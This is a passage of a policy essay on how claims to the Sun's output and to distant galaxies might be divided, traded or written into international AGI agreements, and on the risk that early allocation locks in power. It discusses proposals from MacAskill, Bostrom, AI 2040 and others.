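Rich people could buy up the universe cheaply only if most others sold their shares for little, which one reader of *AI 2040* doubts would happen. If everyone on Earth received a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, the reader argues, there might not be enough money in the world to buy out more than a small minority, even if the rest cared only mildly about what happened in their part. Some people would want to keep their galaxies for religious or more unusual reasons.

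All the assets in the world are worth about $500 trillion. If the 20 billion reachable galaxies were together worth as much, each would sell for $25,000. That is a reasonable upper bound, since buyers would have to hand over all their other assets to pay it. A rough lower bound is $250 a galaxy, or 1 percent of the world's assets for all of them. If a few people bought them all for less, later governments would probably declare the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the owners' probes. Buyers who expected this would bid even less. These prices are in today's money and assume that today's wealth keeps its share of the total as the economy grows, which it may not do if new technology makes present factories and companies worthless.

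Applying the same bounds to the Sun would value an equal share at $560 to $56,000. Half of the Sun's output would then cost between $2.5 trillion and $250 trillion. A large government could pay the lower sum, which is about what the United States produces in a month, but no one could pay the higher one.

Trade would therefore concentrate ownership most when claims were cheap. At the high price, buyers who wanted nine tenths of the Sun would have to give the sellers nine tenths of everything else, and the sellers would then own most of the Earth. At the low price, the buyers would get the same sunlight for less than 1 percent of their wealth. A legal minimum price would block the cheapest takeovers, but owners couldn't sell their claims until someone thought they were worth that much.

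The Sun would probably attract different buyers than the galaxies would. Only very patient people would pay for a galaxy that their probes could not reach for millions of years. Landymore (2026) reports in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, founder of the investment firm Situational Awareness, is saving up for several. Solar collectors might be useful within decades, and their buyers would include companies that need power and governments that want to stay ahead of their rivals. These buyers would bid more, which is good for sellers, but their purchases would also pose the greatest threat to everyone else.

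Even if nobody sold at the start, ownership could slowly concentrate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell argue that once robots can do all the work, nearly all income will go to the robots' owners. *Dos Capital* lists three further conditions for the best long-term investors to end up owning galaxies: governments must never redistribute much, they must respect private property for ever and at any scale, and people must be able to invest sensibly in a world of much cleverer machines. Small holders can't count on all three. People who save more will gradually buy out those who save less if governments do respect property for ever, and a small claim may be no safer than a large one if they don't.

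### Children, copies and AIs

A list of claim holders soon goes out of date as people are born and die. If only people alive on a certain date receive claims, those born later depend on inheritance, and differences in family size soon make their holdings unequal. If children inherit in equal parts, then after three generations each descendant would own eight original shares if every couple had one child, but only an eighth of a share if every couple had four. Each person in the first group would own 64 times as much as each person in the second, even though nobody had sold anything.

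Claims could instead end at death and return to a common pool for newborns. This works while births and deaths roughly balance. If medical advances meant that few people died, the pool would run out, and the state would have to reduce everyone else's shares to provide for newborns.

Reducing everyone's share for each newcomer would reward people for making newcomers. Raising a child takes about 20 years, but a person who could run as software might make copies in an afternoon. *Splitting the Sun Equally* describes someone who buys a lot of computing power, runs a million copies of himself to manipulate the market in shares, and then archives all but one. A million extra claimants among nine billion would reduce everyone else's share by only one part in 9,000, but nine billion copies would take half of the Sun. Nobody knows how much power a copy would need, but at a kilowatt each, a single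 share of sunlight could run about 43 trillion copies.

The obvious defence is to treat all copies of a person as one holder, so that people who copy themselves have to split their share with the copies and gain nothing from the fraud. But copies that lived apart for a century would have different memories, friends and plans, and might reasonably object to being poor because of a decision their original made. Parents could also avoid the rule by raising children, or designing new minds, to be loyal to them without strictly being copies. The law might forbid people to shape a mind for that purpose, though that would be hard to distinguish from a strict upbringing.

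Every kind of newcomer raises the same choice of whether their share should come from whoever created them or from everyone. Under the first option, people who have many children or make many copies of themselves leave their descendants poor, while the second gives the most to those who multiply fastest. A compromise would give each new person a small share from the common pool, enough to live on, and leave the rest to inheritance. It would still need a limit on how many people join the pool each year.

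AIs make the limit more urgent, because a company can copy an AI as easily as a file. An equal claim for each running copy would give most of the Sun to whoever owned the most computers. But AIs could still acquire claims later without receiving any at the start. In *Personhood for digital minds is good*, Harsimony (2026) argues that the law should let digital minds own property and trade, and hold them liable for the damage they do, much as it does with companies, leaving the question of votes for later. Harsimony expects that AIs with these rights would work and invest more, because they would own what they earned.

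People selling sunlight would benefit from AI buyers, since more bidders mean higher prices. But AIs that worked around the clock and spent little on themselves could save far more than people do. If claims were tradable, AIs might own most of the Sun within a few generations without breaking any rule. If claims were inalienable, AIs could only rent them, and people with nothing else to sell would still have an income from the rent.

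## Putting space resources into agreements about AGI

Governments would have to agree on any of these schemes and then hold one another to them. A negotiation about AI could bring the right governments together before anyone has a factory on the Moon. One option is therefore to settle who owns space, or at least part of it, in a clause of an agreement about AGI.

Much of the case for including space resources in agreements about AGI rests on timing. A country that leads in AI still depends on others for chips and customers, while a self-sufficient industry in space would not. Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites, illustrates the difference. The United States had the money and technology to build the network alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*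 (2025). It chose a joint project largely to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. But it also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them, whereas solar collectors that power factories in orbit need no ground stations.

Countries could also trade shares of space resources for restraint in AI. To use invented numbers, suppose the United States would lose 10 points from a joint slowdown, because it would give up part of its lead, and China would gain 30. Suppose also that a treaty gave the United States 60 percent of the Sun's output and China 40 percent, and that the United States would gain 25 points from it while China would lose 5, because China thinks it could do better by competing. The United States would reject the first deal and China would reject the second, but if they signed both together, the United States would gain 15 points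 and China 25. The trade works only if both governments believe the space shares have real value.

One set of inspectors might serve both the AGI and space parts of the agreement. Factories run by AI need chips, so inspectors who count the output of every chip plant could also record how many chips go into robots and rockets. This would stop working once factories in space made their own chips.

### An Intelsat for AGI

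MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) ends with the most concrete draft, a treaty text in plain English. Several governments would jointly own a project to build AGI and then superintelligence, and would stop training the most advanced models outside it. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Together they have about 9 percent of the world's people. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making chips. MacAskill leaves out China because he presumes the United States would refuse, and Taiwan because its absence would make it easier for China to join later. Both could buy in as ordinary members, Taiwan under the name "Chinese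 Taipei".

| Holder | Share of the project's equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15 percent | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 percent, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population | In proportion to equity |
| Later buyers | 23 percent, sold in stages | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

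The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or whether a country is in good standing, need two thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the founders together would have 67 percent, just enough. But if companies and individuals, whose shares carry no votes, bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes. The United States would then hold 52 of those 77 points, slightly more than two thirds, and could make major decisions alone too. Also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founders would prevent this. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes that condition, but the treaty text omits it.

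The treaty text never mentions space. The closest provision is the last item in a list of benefits for countries in good standing: "Commitments to give a fair share of newly-valuable resources." To qualify, a country must not have tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without permission, and must not have attacked a member, including by hacking. Members receive these benefits plus others of their own. A country that falls out of good standing loses the benefits and is shut out of all AI-related trade.

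Sunlight close to the Sun fits the phrase "newly-valuable resources" well, since it is worth almost nothing now and could be worth a great deal later. But the text does not define the phrase or specify what share would be fair and who would hand it over. Although enforcing the project's agreements takes two thirds of the votes, these questions are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States, which has a simple majority, could apparently decide what "fair" means.

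A drafter could fix this by adding two sentences, one stating that the resources include energy and matter beyond the Earth, and another adding the division of those resources to the list of major decisions. The drafter could leave the shares for later, which would fit Forethought's general advice to delay decisions about space and keep new global arrangements explicitly temporary. The treaty is itself interim, with definitive terms due by 2045 at the latest.

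If the members divided sunlight in proportion to their equity, the United States would get 52 percent. Under square-root values, it would prefer this to a contest if it thought its chance of winning everything was below about 72 percent. Under Moorhouse's logarithmic values, the threshold is about 93 percent. So the United States might accept a project that gives it a majority in space too, though that majority also makes the project hard to defend to everyone else.

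In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a second posting of the plan, MacAskill (2026) adds that he has become more hesitant about any such project since he first wrote the plan. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that AI research will speed up only moderately and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI do what people want. He describes the plan as work in progress and says he does not currently intend to continue this line of research.

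### Growth zones in AI 2040

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China are the only principal parties to a 2029 deal not to race each other to superintelligence. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, move existing chips into data centres that both sides may inspect, and make AI research public. From then on they raise the permitted level of AI capability together. They pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts and build superintelligence in 2040.

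The planners think China would sign, partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

AI as good as the best human experts would still make economies grow very fast, and a difference in speed could upset the balance that the chip rules were meant to preserve. In the essay's example, the US economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. The first multiplies by 2.5 every year and the second by 2, so the ratio between them grows by a quarter each year. After ten years it has grown by a factor of

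(2.5 / 2)¹⁰ = 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

The essay rounds this to nine and concludes that the United States could then easily crush China. The calculation assumes that the two economies start out equal. If the US economy started out about one and a half times as large as China's, as it is today, it would end up about 14 times as large.

The scenario's remedy is to confine growth that relies on AI to special economic zones, which all parties monitor closely. Monitoring would let China see the gap widening, but to close it the two sides also need limits on how fast the zones may grow. A footnote in *AI 2040* mentions "severe limits on AI progress and robot production" that governments negotiate. Even with these limits, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* similarly describes an economy that roughly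 doubles every year and employs only 8 percent of Americans by the middle of the decade.

*Introducing Plan A* does not mention industry in space, so it is unclear whether the zones cover it. Read literally, a rule that allows fast growth only inside the zones would forbid it everywhere else, including on the Moon, so a lunar factory would need its own zone. No state can mark out lunar territory for this purpose, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids claims of sovereignty. The parties could instead define a zone by the equipment in it, since the treaty leaves each spacecraft under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it.

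If an agreement's limits applied only on Earth, companies would have a reason to build on the Moon. Waste heat would give them another reason. In the example with 150 percent annual growth, the US economy becomes about 9,500 times larger in ten years. The United States now uses roughly a sixth of the world's energy. If its energy use rose in step with output, it would reach about a sixth of the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. Fusion plants producing that much power would warm the planet by well over ten degrees Celsius. Even under the scenario's own limits, the world's energy use would rise 200-fold. If fusion supplied that increase, the heat would add at least two degrees, most of it in the last few years before 2040, which would leave some pressure to move industry off the Earth.

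The 2029 deal also leaves ownership open. The tradable claims in the epilogue come only after superintelligence, so for eleven years the growth zones are the main barrier to a first industrializer taking the rest of the solar system. The essay doesn't say whether the zones apply there, although the answer matters a good deal.

### A grand bargain between the United States and China

Parrack and Davidson discuss why the American lead in space launch could shape a "grand bargain" with China even if no space race happens. Forethought's summary of their conversation gives no terms for the bargain, but it describes the military threat that might lie behind one.

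Part of that threat concerns nuclear weapons. Parrack and Davidson ask whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. A country with enough interceptors in orbit might hope to shoot down most of the missiles fired at it, so its rival could no longer count on being able to retaliate. Parrack expects the United States to build this capability but hold back from using it.

A country can win concessions by agreeing to limit a capability, even one it does not use. The United States might promise to cap its interceptors, keep access to orbit open and recognize a Chinese share of the Sun's output. In return, China might accept inspections of its data centres and slower AI development. Each side would give up something the other fears. Governments that do not believe in Dyson swarms would be more likely to accept this version, because each promise would be valuable even if an industrial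 explosion never came.

Timing is also a problem. The United States' lead in rockets gives it the most bargaining power before China catches up, so it has a reason to make a deal early. China has a reason to wait because it might get better terms later, but it would risk the United States making its lead permanent in the meantime.

### Shares in a company that might own the Sun

Under the last approach, which needs no treaty about space, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. Bostrom (2025) suggests this in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Rivals such as China would be welcome to invest, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent per country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks present arrangements are already close to this, since anyone can buy shares in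 several of the large companies involved.

Bostrom proposes no rule for space resources. But if a company's AI built industry in space, the company's shareholders would indirectly own whatever it acquired there. Suppose such a company were worth $10 trillion today and later gained the right to 60 percent of the Sun's output. Someone who held $10,000 of its shares today would own a billionth of the company. Her indirect share of the Sun's output would be more than five times what she would get if all of it were divided equally among nine billion people. Someone with no savings to invest would own nothing. The investor's percentage stake would shrink whenever the company issued new shares to others. If a competitor got to the Sun first, her stake would be worthless, and she would have a claim to the Sun's output only if she had also bought shares in the competitor.

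The model is attractive mainly because it relies on property law, which courts already enforce and which powerful people have a stake in defending. Bostrom argues that a treaty organisation like Intelsat would take longer to set up and would need a lot of government money. But property law is weakest in space. The American act of 2015 would let a company own the ore it extracts, but no law settles who owns the sunlight reaching an orbit.

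Bostrom also compares the inequality of different arrangements using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. If the US government took over AGI and every American had an equal stake, it would be 0.96, because 95.8 percent of humanity would have nothing. Open investment is therefore slightly less unequal than American nationalization, but both are far from equal.

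Very unequal shares might still leave everyone rich. Bostrom observes that if one person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent of them, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. The argument also works within our solar system. If someone who owned a thousandth of the Sun's output gave away 0.1 percent of that share, each of nine billion people would get 43 gigawatts, more than 20 million times what the average person uses now.

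Sharing energy generously would not spread control, though, and neither would some kinds of shares. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If a tenth of a company's shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that tenth would have 99 percent of the votes. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but a company that expected to own much of the solar system would have little commercial reason to spread them.

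Critics also dislike giving an extra share of the universe to the founders and early backers of AI companies, whom they blame for putting everyone at risk. Governments could reduce these windfalls by taxing the largest gains at higher rates, as long as the rates stayed low enough that investors still trusted the promise not to seize the companies.

### Drafts and official plans that leave space out

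Other proposals for AI agreements do not address space resources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban large training runs and put AI chips under international monitoring, but it has no clause on space resources.

The most prominent government proposal of late 2026, Britain's "Manchester Compact", also leaves space resources out of its announced aims. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt the compact. The compact would call for human intervention, reporting of incidents and independent safety checks,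 according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

The G20 would be a reasonable place to raise space resources, since its members include the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan, all of which have launched their own rockets. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the British effort needs American and Chinese support, and it is not clear that a clause about dividing the Sun would help win it.

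### A second hard subject

Negotiators may not want to risk a possibly urgent agreement about AI over resources that nobody can use yet. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a discouraging precedent. The United States liked its rules on navigation but refused to sign it in 1982, mainly because it objected to the part about mining the deep seabed, an industry that did not yet exist. Other governments rewrote that part in 1994 to meet the American objections, but the US Senate has still not approved the treaty.

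Supporters of a combined deal can reply that adding subjects also creates more room for trades, as in the example where neither half was acceptable alone. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the parties care about space. Parties that care a lot have something to trade, and those that barely care may accept a vague promise, such as Toby Ord's clause on other star systems, because it requires little of them. The risk is greatest between these cases, when one influential group cares enough to block the treaty and nobody else cares enough to offer concessions for its consent, which is roughly what happened with American mining companies in the seabed talks.

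Governments could also sign two treaties on the same day, so that a failure to approve one would not block the other. But this would weaken the trade. A country that had slowed its AI development in exchange for a share of the Sun would want to be free to speed up again if the other side dropped the space treaty.

### States outside the deal

Countries that had no part in the talks would have little reason to respect the agreement. A treaty binds only the countries that sign it, and all others would keep the right of free access under the Outer Space Treaty.

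MacAskill calls his list of founders unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. He sets aside 10 percent for countries in good standing to give those outside the list a reason to cooperate. If the 10 percent applied to sunlight and every country qualified, each person would get on average about a tenth of an equal share, or about 250 times the whole world's present energy use. Few governments would turn that down if the alternative were nothing. Those that accepted might still challenge the division once they could reach space themselves.

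In *AI 2040*, other countries become observers with almost no voting power. They receive access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. *Introducing Plan A* treats this arrangement as a courtesy, since no other country could do much with AI anyway. Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, pointing out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union all have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. He is surely right about the Netherlands, because the most advanced chip factories need Dutch machines. The argument does not help Kenya, which has nothing comparable to withhold and would depend on others' sense of fairness or on a coalition with countries that have leverage.

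### Whether the politics could work

Friedman's larger complaint is that *AI 2040* assumes away the hardest problem, which is that the United States and China would disagree about who keeps the lead even if both feared uncontrolled AI. The scenario attracts China by giving its companies access to American research and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal instead preserved the American lead, Beijing would regard it as containment. Better inspections would not resolve either objection, because both are to the terms of the deal.

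Offering shares of space resources is one way to change the terms of an agreement about AGI. A larger share of the Sun might compensate the United States for a smaller lead in AI. But the United States would lose its lead at once, and would receive its share decades later only if China kept its word. A president facing an election in two years would probably not find the exchange attractive.

Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out its side of an agreement. The American president cannot simply take command of private laboratories and data centres, because Congress, the courts and the states all have a say. China's government can direct industry but is badly suited to letting foreigners audit facilities with military links. These objections apply at least as strongly to space, because the US government depends on one private company for most of its launches, and many American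 and Chinese space programmes are military.

A reader commenting on the release of *AI 2040* raises a more basic difficulty, which is that politicians do not yet see AI and competition with China as one problem. A combined deal would require them to connect both to the ownership of the Sun.

According to Friedman, individual planners put the chance of something like the deal at 3 to 15 percent, and estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that it would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, the deal would have about a 13 percent chance of lasting 31 years, the time an industry that doubles every year needs to double 31 times. A clause on space that depended on the deal would probably fail with it.

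The agreement could also fail at a bad time, when each side has far more equipment to send into space than it had when it signed. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, reports Davidson's criticism that the scenario builds up "dry tinder", meaning computing power that the rules keep away from AI research but that its owners could quickly redirect if the rules broke down. Robots and rocket factories would build up in the growth zones in a similar way over a decade of monitored growth. Larsen suggests studying a version of the plan that limits computing power itself, and a limit on robot production would similarly limit industrial capacity.

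MacAskill responds to doubts about feasibility by arguing that political sentiment can change suddenly. If leaders came to believe that an intelligence explosion was near, countries that feared losing all power might make threats and accept terms that now look absurd, so it would help to have a draft ready. *Introducing Plan A* makes the same argument for having plans ready before a crisis. This is a good reason to write the clauses but less of a reason to expect a good result, because leaders who negotiate in a panic may take whatever draft is available, including one that doesn't define a "fair share".

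Friedman would start smaller, with obligations that are narrow, easy to check and reversible. His examples for AI include crisis hotlines, advance notice of certain activities, and relief from export controls in return for cooperation. For space, governments might promise to announce any machine designed to copy itself before launching it, and to let the other side's engineers watch the tests. These promises would not divide up any resources, but governments could make them without first agreeing on the value of the Sun.

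## The objection that early allocation locks in power

A division of the Sun could be much harder to reverse than a promise to announce self-copying machines, which a government can withdraw if it turns out badly. Critics object to early allocation for three reasons. The division might copy today's distribution of power or wealth. People would make it without knowing what the resources are for or who will exist to have a say. And AI might enforce it indefinitely, so nobody could correct a mistake.

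### Copying today's power

The objection that early allocation locks in power assumes that those with more power or wealth today would get larger shares, that these shares would give them power later, and that power would otherwise change hands.

Power has changed hands before. In 1990 China produced a little under 2 percent of world output and Japan about 14 percent. Today China produces 17 percent and Japan about 4. If governments had divided the Sun in 1990 in proportion to economic output, Japan would now own about eight times as much of it as China.

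Whether shares follow power depends on the allocation rule. Equal shares for every person would give India more than four times as much as the United States, which would not match the current balance of power. But if governments held the claims for their citizens, the division would still give every existing regime secure resources. A treaty that protected 40 percent of the Sun for the Chinese government might also keep the Communist Party in power when it would otherwise have been removed. A treaty might similarly protect a future American government that had stopped holding elections.

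In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that early shares of star systems turn into lasting power. If defending a star system takes far fewer resources than attacking it, whoever gets it first can keep it for good. Under "finders keepers", the strongest groups when settlement starts would stay strongest. An auction would favour whoever is richest at the time. A principled procedure avoids both problems but does lasting damage if the principle is wrong.

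The lock-in objection is weaker inside the solar system. Light takes about three minutes to travel from the Sun to Mercury and a little over four hours to Neptune, so an attacker is never far away, and a thin solar collector is an easy target. Owners of solar-system resources would therefore be less secure than owners of distant stars. That makes an unfair division easier to overturn, though perhaps only by force.

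### Deciding in ignorance

In his Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill lists questions that anyone dividing up space has to answer. If everyone gets an equal share, does "everyone" include future generations, past ones or digital people? What should happen to the shares of people who do not value owning distant stars? How much of space should people leave as nature reserves, and how much should they own in common? He has no good answers. He also expects almost all future beings to be digital. If he is right, a division among the nine billion humans of the 2030s would leave out nearly everyone who will ever live.

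This objection assumes that later people will know more and will be free to act on what they know. They probably will know more, at least about which minds can suffer and how a collector or an asteroid can be used, but their freedom is less certain. Forethought's essay on persistence discusses the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may work similarly. But people who can design their successors can choose what those successors want, and people who can edit their own minds might make themselves permanently certain of a religion or loyal to a party. If the decision is postponed for 50 years, the people who make it might have given up the ability to change their minds.

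Uncertainty also makes agreement easier, because no contender knows who will win. The best time to divide the solar system would be after people have worked out what they want it for and before any contender has gained a lead. AI might help people work out what they want before there is a factory on the Moon, but only if research on the rights of digital minds moves faster than research on rockets and robots.

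### How AI could make a division last

Rulers have never managed to fix a division of property permanently, because they die, their successors want something else, and later officials reinterpret the old rules. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to avoid these problems. It would train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then either put the AGI in charge of the country or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution. Keeping copies of the AGI in several places would protect it against sabotage. Working copies might drift as they learned, so the government could reload the original and have it check them. MacAskill compares this to asking Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

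Two rivals could make a treaty last in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. They would need to read an AI's goals from the numbers inside its neural network. MacAskill thinks this should be possible in principle once researchers understand those networks much better.

A division of resources can last even if people are able to change it. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because the people in power may be able to change a rule but never want to. Death used to limit how long that could go on, but it would not limit a ruler who lives indefinitely or fills the government with copies of himself.

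A temporary arrangement could also become permanent through what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government can hold power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and the 20 to secure another 40. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, the leaders have a 48 percent chance of completing seven steps, which take 1,270 years. If they instead faced a 10 percent risk of losing power every decade, their chance of lasting that long would be less than one in 600,000.

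All of this depends on AI that keeps a fixed goal through centuries of learning, which nobody has built. MacAskill is not confident that lock-in will happen. He estimates that the variance in how good the long-term future will be, a measure of how much is still undecided, will fall by only about a third this century. But even a moderate chance of permanence makes the other two complaints far more serious, because people can fix an unfair or poorly informed division only while they can reopen it.

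### Why leaving it open is not neutral

If governments decline to divide the solar system, they leave it to whoever arrives first. MacAskill calls this default "seizers keepers" and thinks it could squander almost all of the future's potential value. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also warns of a serious risk that the winner would lock in present values.

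The default of leaving ownership open has official backing in the United States. Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, reports that a White House proclamation of 3 November 2026 asserts America's right to develop and settle the solar system under US law. Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, quotes it as declaring the solar system open to "a permanent presence by American citizens". NASA plans to spend about $20 billion over seven years on a base at the Moon's south pole, and SpaceX's share-sale filing describes lunar factories that would build satellites from local material. Salter adds that private settlements may be easier to reconcile with international law than public ones. The beneficiary of leaving ownership open might therefore be a company.

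A contest could easily produce a worse lock-in than a flawed agreement. If each side's capacity to capture sunlight doubles every year, a seven-year lead gives the winner more than 99 percent of the sunlight, while a division by economic output would give the United States 26 percent. A contest would also give the resources to whoever had working rockets and robots first, without anyone asking what the resources are for. The winner could then use the same kind of AI to keep what it had taken.

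This is a good answer to people who would rather do nothing, but it does not show that dividing the resources is better than a moratorium, which would also stop the first arrival from taking everything. A contest is also not always so lopsided. A one-year lead gives a split of 67 to 33, which is not obviously worse than a treaty in which two governments take half each and shut everyone else out.

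A bad division of resources may also last longer if everyone has signed it than if one country seized its share. A country that received most of the Sun by treaty could call on every signatory to defend its title, whereas if it had simply taken that share, others could treat it as a lawbreaker and challenge it for as long as they had the means.

### Laws that expire

One remedy is to make the division temporary. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after, for example, 20 years unless people renew them. He cites a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation", and that every constitution and law therefore expires naturally after 19 years.

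Jefferson took the figure of 19 years from mortality tables. About half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within that time, so a law would no longer have the consent of a living majority. If medicine kept today's adults alive indefinitely, the majority that made a law would still be alive after 19 years, and Jefferson's calculation would give no expiry date.

Madison replied in 1790 with an objection that applies even better to space. He wrote that most property rights rest on laws, so if the laws lapsed, people who wanted the old distribution back would struggle violently with people who wanted a new one. Uncertainty about the outcome would discourage work in the meantime and favour the enterprising over everyone else.

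Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, is a more encouraging precedent. It started under interim agreements. Talks on definitive agreements began five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The revision also reduced the voting power of the strongest member, the United States, which had started with 61 percent of the votes. The definitive agreements capped each member's share at 40 percent.

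But the United States still needed the other members, whereas the owner of a self-sufficient factory on the Moon would need no partners. The talks also took four years, during which Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force. An industry that doubles every year would grow 16-fold in that time.

MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after the world's computers have done a set amount of computation, instead of after a set number of years. This has some appeal if AIs do most of the thinking, because far more discovery and argument would then happen in a year than happens now. Suppose a law lasts for as much computation as the world would do in 20 years at its present rate. If computing power doubles every year, the law expires after just under four years. A second term of the same amount of computation lasts less than one year and a third about seven months, so legislators would have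 to hand the renewals to AI to keep up.

A clock of this kind would also be easy to manipulate, because whoever owned most of the computers would control it. The owner could run pointless calculations to trigger a renewal while its bargaining position was good, or hide some of its machines to delay one. Setting a minimum and maximum number of years between renewals would limit this, but the timing would then depend mostly on the calendar again.

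### Releasing the resources in stages

Another remedy is to release the resources in stages, as in the *AI 2040* supplement's schedule of a tenth now, a tenth after a century and a tenth after a millennium. Each round could correct mistakes made in the one before, and some resources would remain for people born after the first round.

The schedule works better for allocating galaxies than for allocating sunlight. If each tenth kept taking ten times as long to arrive as the one before, the final tenth would arrive after ten billion years, about five billion years after the Sun stopped shining. Delay also wastes sunlight, because any that nobody collects is lost, whereas the metal in an asteroid will still be there in a century.

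The bigger difficulty is that whoever controlled the first tenth of the Sun's output would in effect control the rest. That tenth is more than 200 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A lunar industry that began with one gigawatt and doubled every year would need about 55 years to use that much, and would then have to stop growing for 45 years until the next release. If it kept doubling instead, it could take the other nine tenths in just over three years, and nobody outside the first tenth would have the means to stop it. A staged release can protect later generations only if it divides the first stage among enough independent owners to stop one another from taking the reserve.

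Governments could also allocate only the nearest resources at first. In one version for the galaxy, they would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light-years to a later competition or civic process. Distance would provide much of the enforcement, because no ship can cross a shell in less than 1,000 years. People who used the first round to become far more capable would have an unfair advantage in later rounds, but there would be plenty of time to find a correction.

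Nothing in the solar system is far enough away for this to work. Choosing which resources to allocate first is also a problem. Starting with the resources nearest Earth would divide the Moon but leave Mercury and the inner orbits, which matter most for a Dyson swarm, to whoever gets there first. Starting with those nearest the Sun would settle almost everything in the first round, because collectors there can shade everything farther out.

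### Security against revision

Each of these remedies makes the division less secure. If people can reopen it, the strongest party can too, and everyone has a reason to spend the years before the next division preparing for it. Without a way to reopen it, the errors of the 2030s stay in force. Forethought's plan for AI guards on interstellar probes has the same problem. A code that is too broad and too hard to update could cut off moral progress, but rogue actors could alter one that is too easy to update.

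Builders would not worry much about the loss of security, because an industry that doubles every year recovers its costs quickly. A company with a 20-year claim would keep investing until a year or two before the claim expired. Madison's fear that uncertainty would discourage work applies mainly when growth is slow.

The loss falls on parties who give up something now for a share they cannot use until much later. Suppose China accepts slower AI development in return for 40 percent of the Sun's output. If its industry in space begins with one gigawatt and doubles every year, it will take 57 years to use its full share. A 20-year guarantee would expire long before the limit mattered. In effect, China would get only a place at the next negotiation, and the value of that place would depend entirely on its strength at the time.

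Even so, there is a reason to accept some insecurity. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a reader argues that when there are plausible arguments for opposite policies, planners should prefer one they can amend. The reader was discussing the publication of all AI research, which nobody can undo. A permanent division of the solar system would be just as hard to undo, and people are no closer to agreeing on who should get what.

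### Who could refuse in year 20?

Suppose governments divide the inner solar system, from Mercury to the asteroid belt, for 20 years. The United States and China receive 40 percent each, and all other countries share the remaining 20 percent. The agreement lapses unless the parties renew it. In the first year, one of the two powers starts a one-gigawatt industry on the Moon, which then doubles every year.

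The table judges the leader's strength at each renewal by comparing its power supply in space with the power used by industry on Earth. It assumes that waste heat stops industry on Earth from growing once that industry uses a tenth as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun, about a thousand times what people use today.

| Renewal | Leader's power in space | Compared with all industry on Earth | Part of the Sun's output |
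|---|---|---|---|
| Year 20 | 10¹⁵ watts | 6 percent | 3 trillionths |
| Year 40 | 10²¹ watts | 65,000 times | 3 millionths |
| Year 60 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ watts, if it keeps to its share | 9 billion times | 40 percent |

If the leader owns all the industry in space and a quarter of the industry on Earth, its total power supply overtakes everyone else's combined in about year 23. The first renewal comes shortly before that, in year 20, when the leader is already rich but the other countries can still insist on terms. By the second renewal they have no leverage left, although the leader is still using only a few millionths of the Sun's output.

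The margin is thin, because if the lunar industry had started with ten gigawatts instead of one, the leader would have passed the rest of the world shortly before the first renewal. Without refusing to renegotiate, it could agree to talks, keep the old terms in force while they lasted, as Intelsat did, and return four years later in a dominant position. A leader that expects to be much stronger soon therefore has a strong incentive to propose a short extension.

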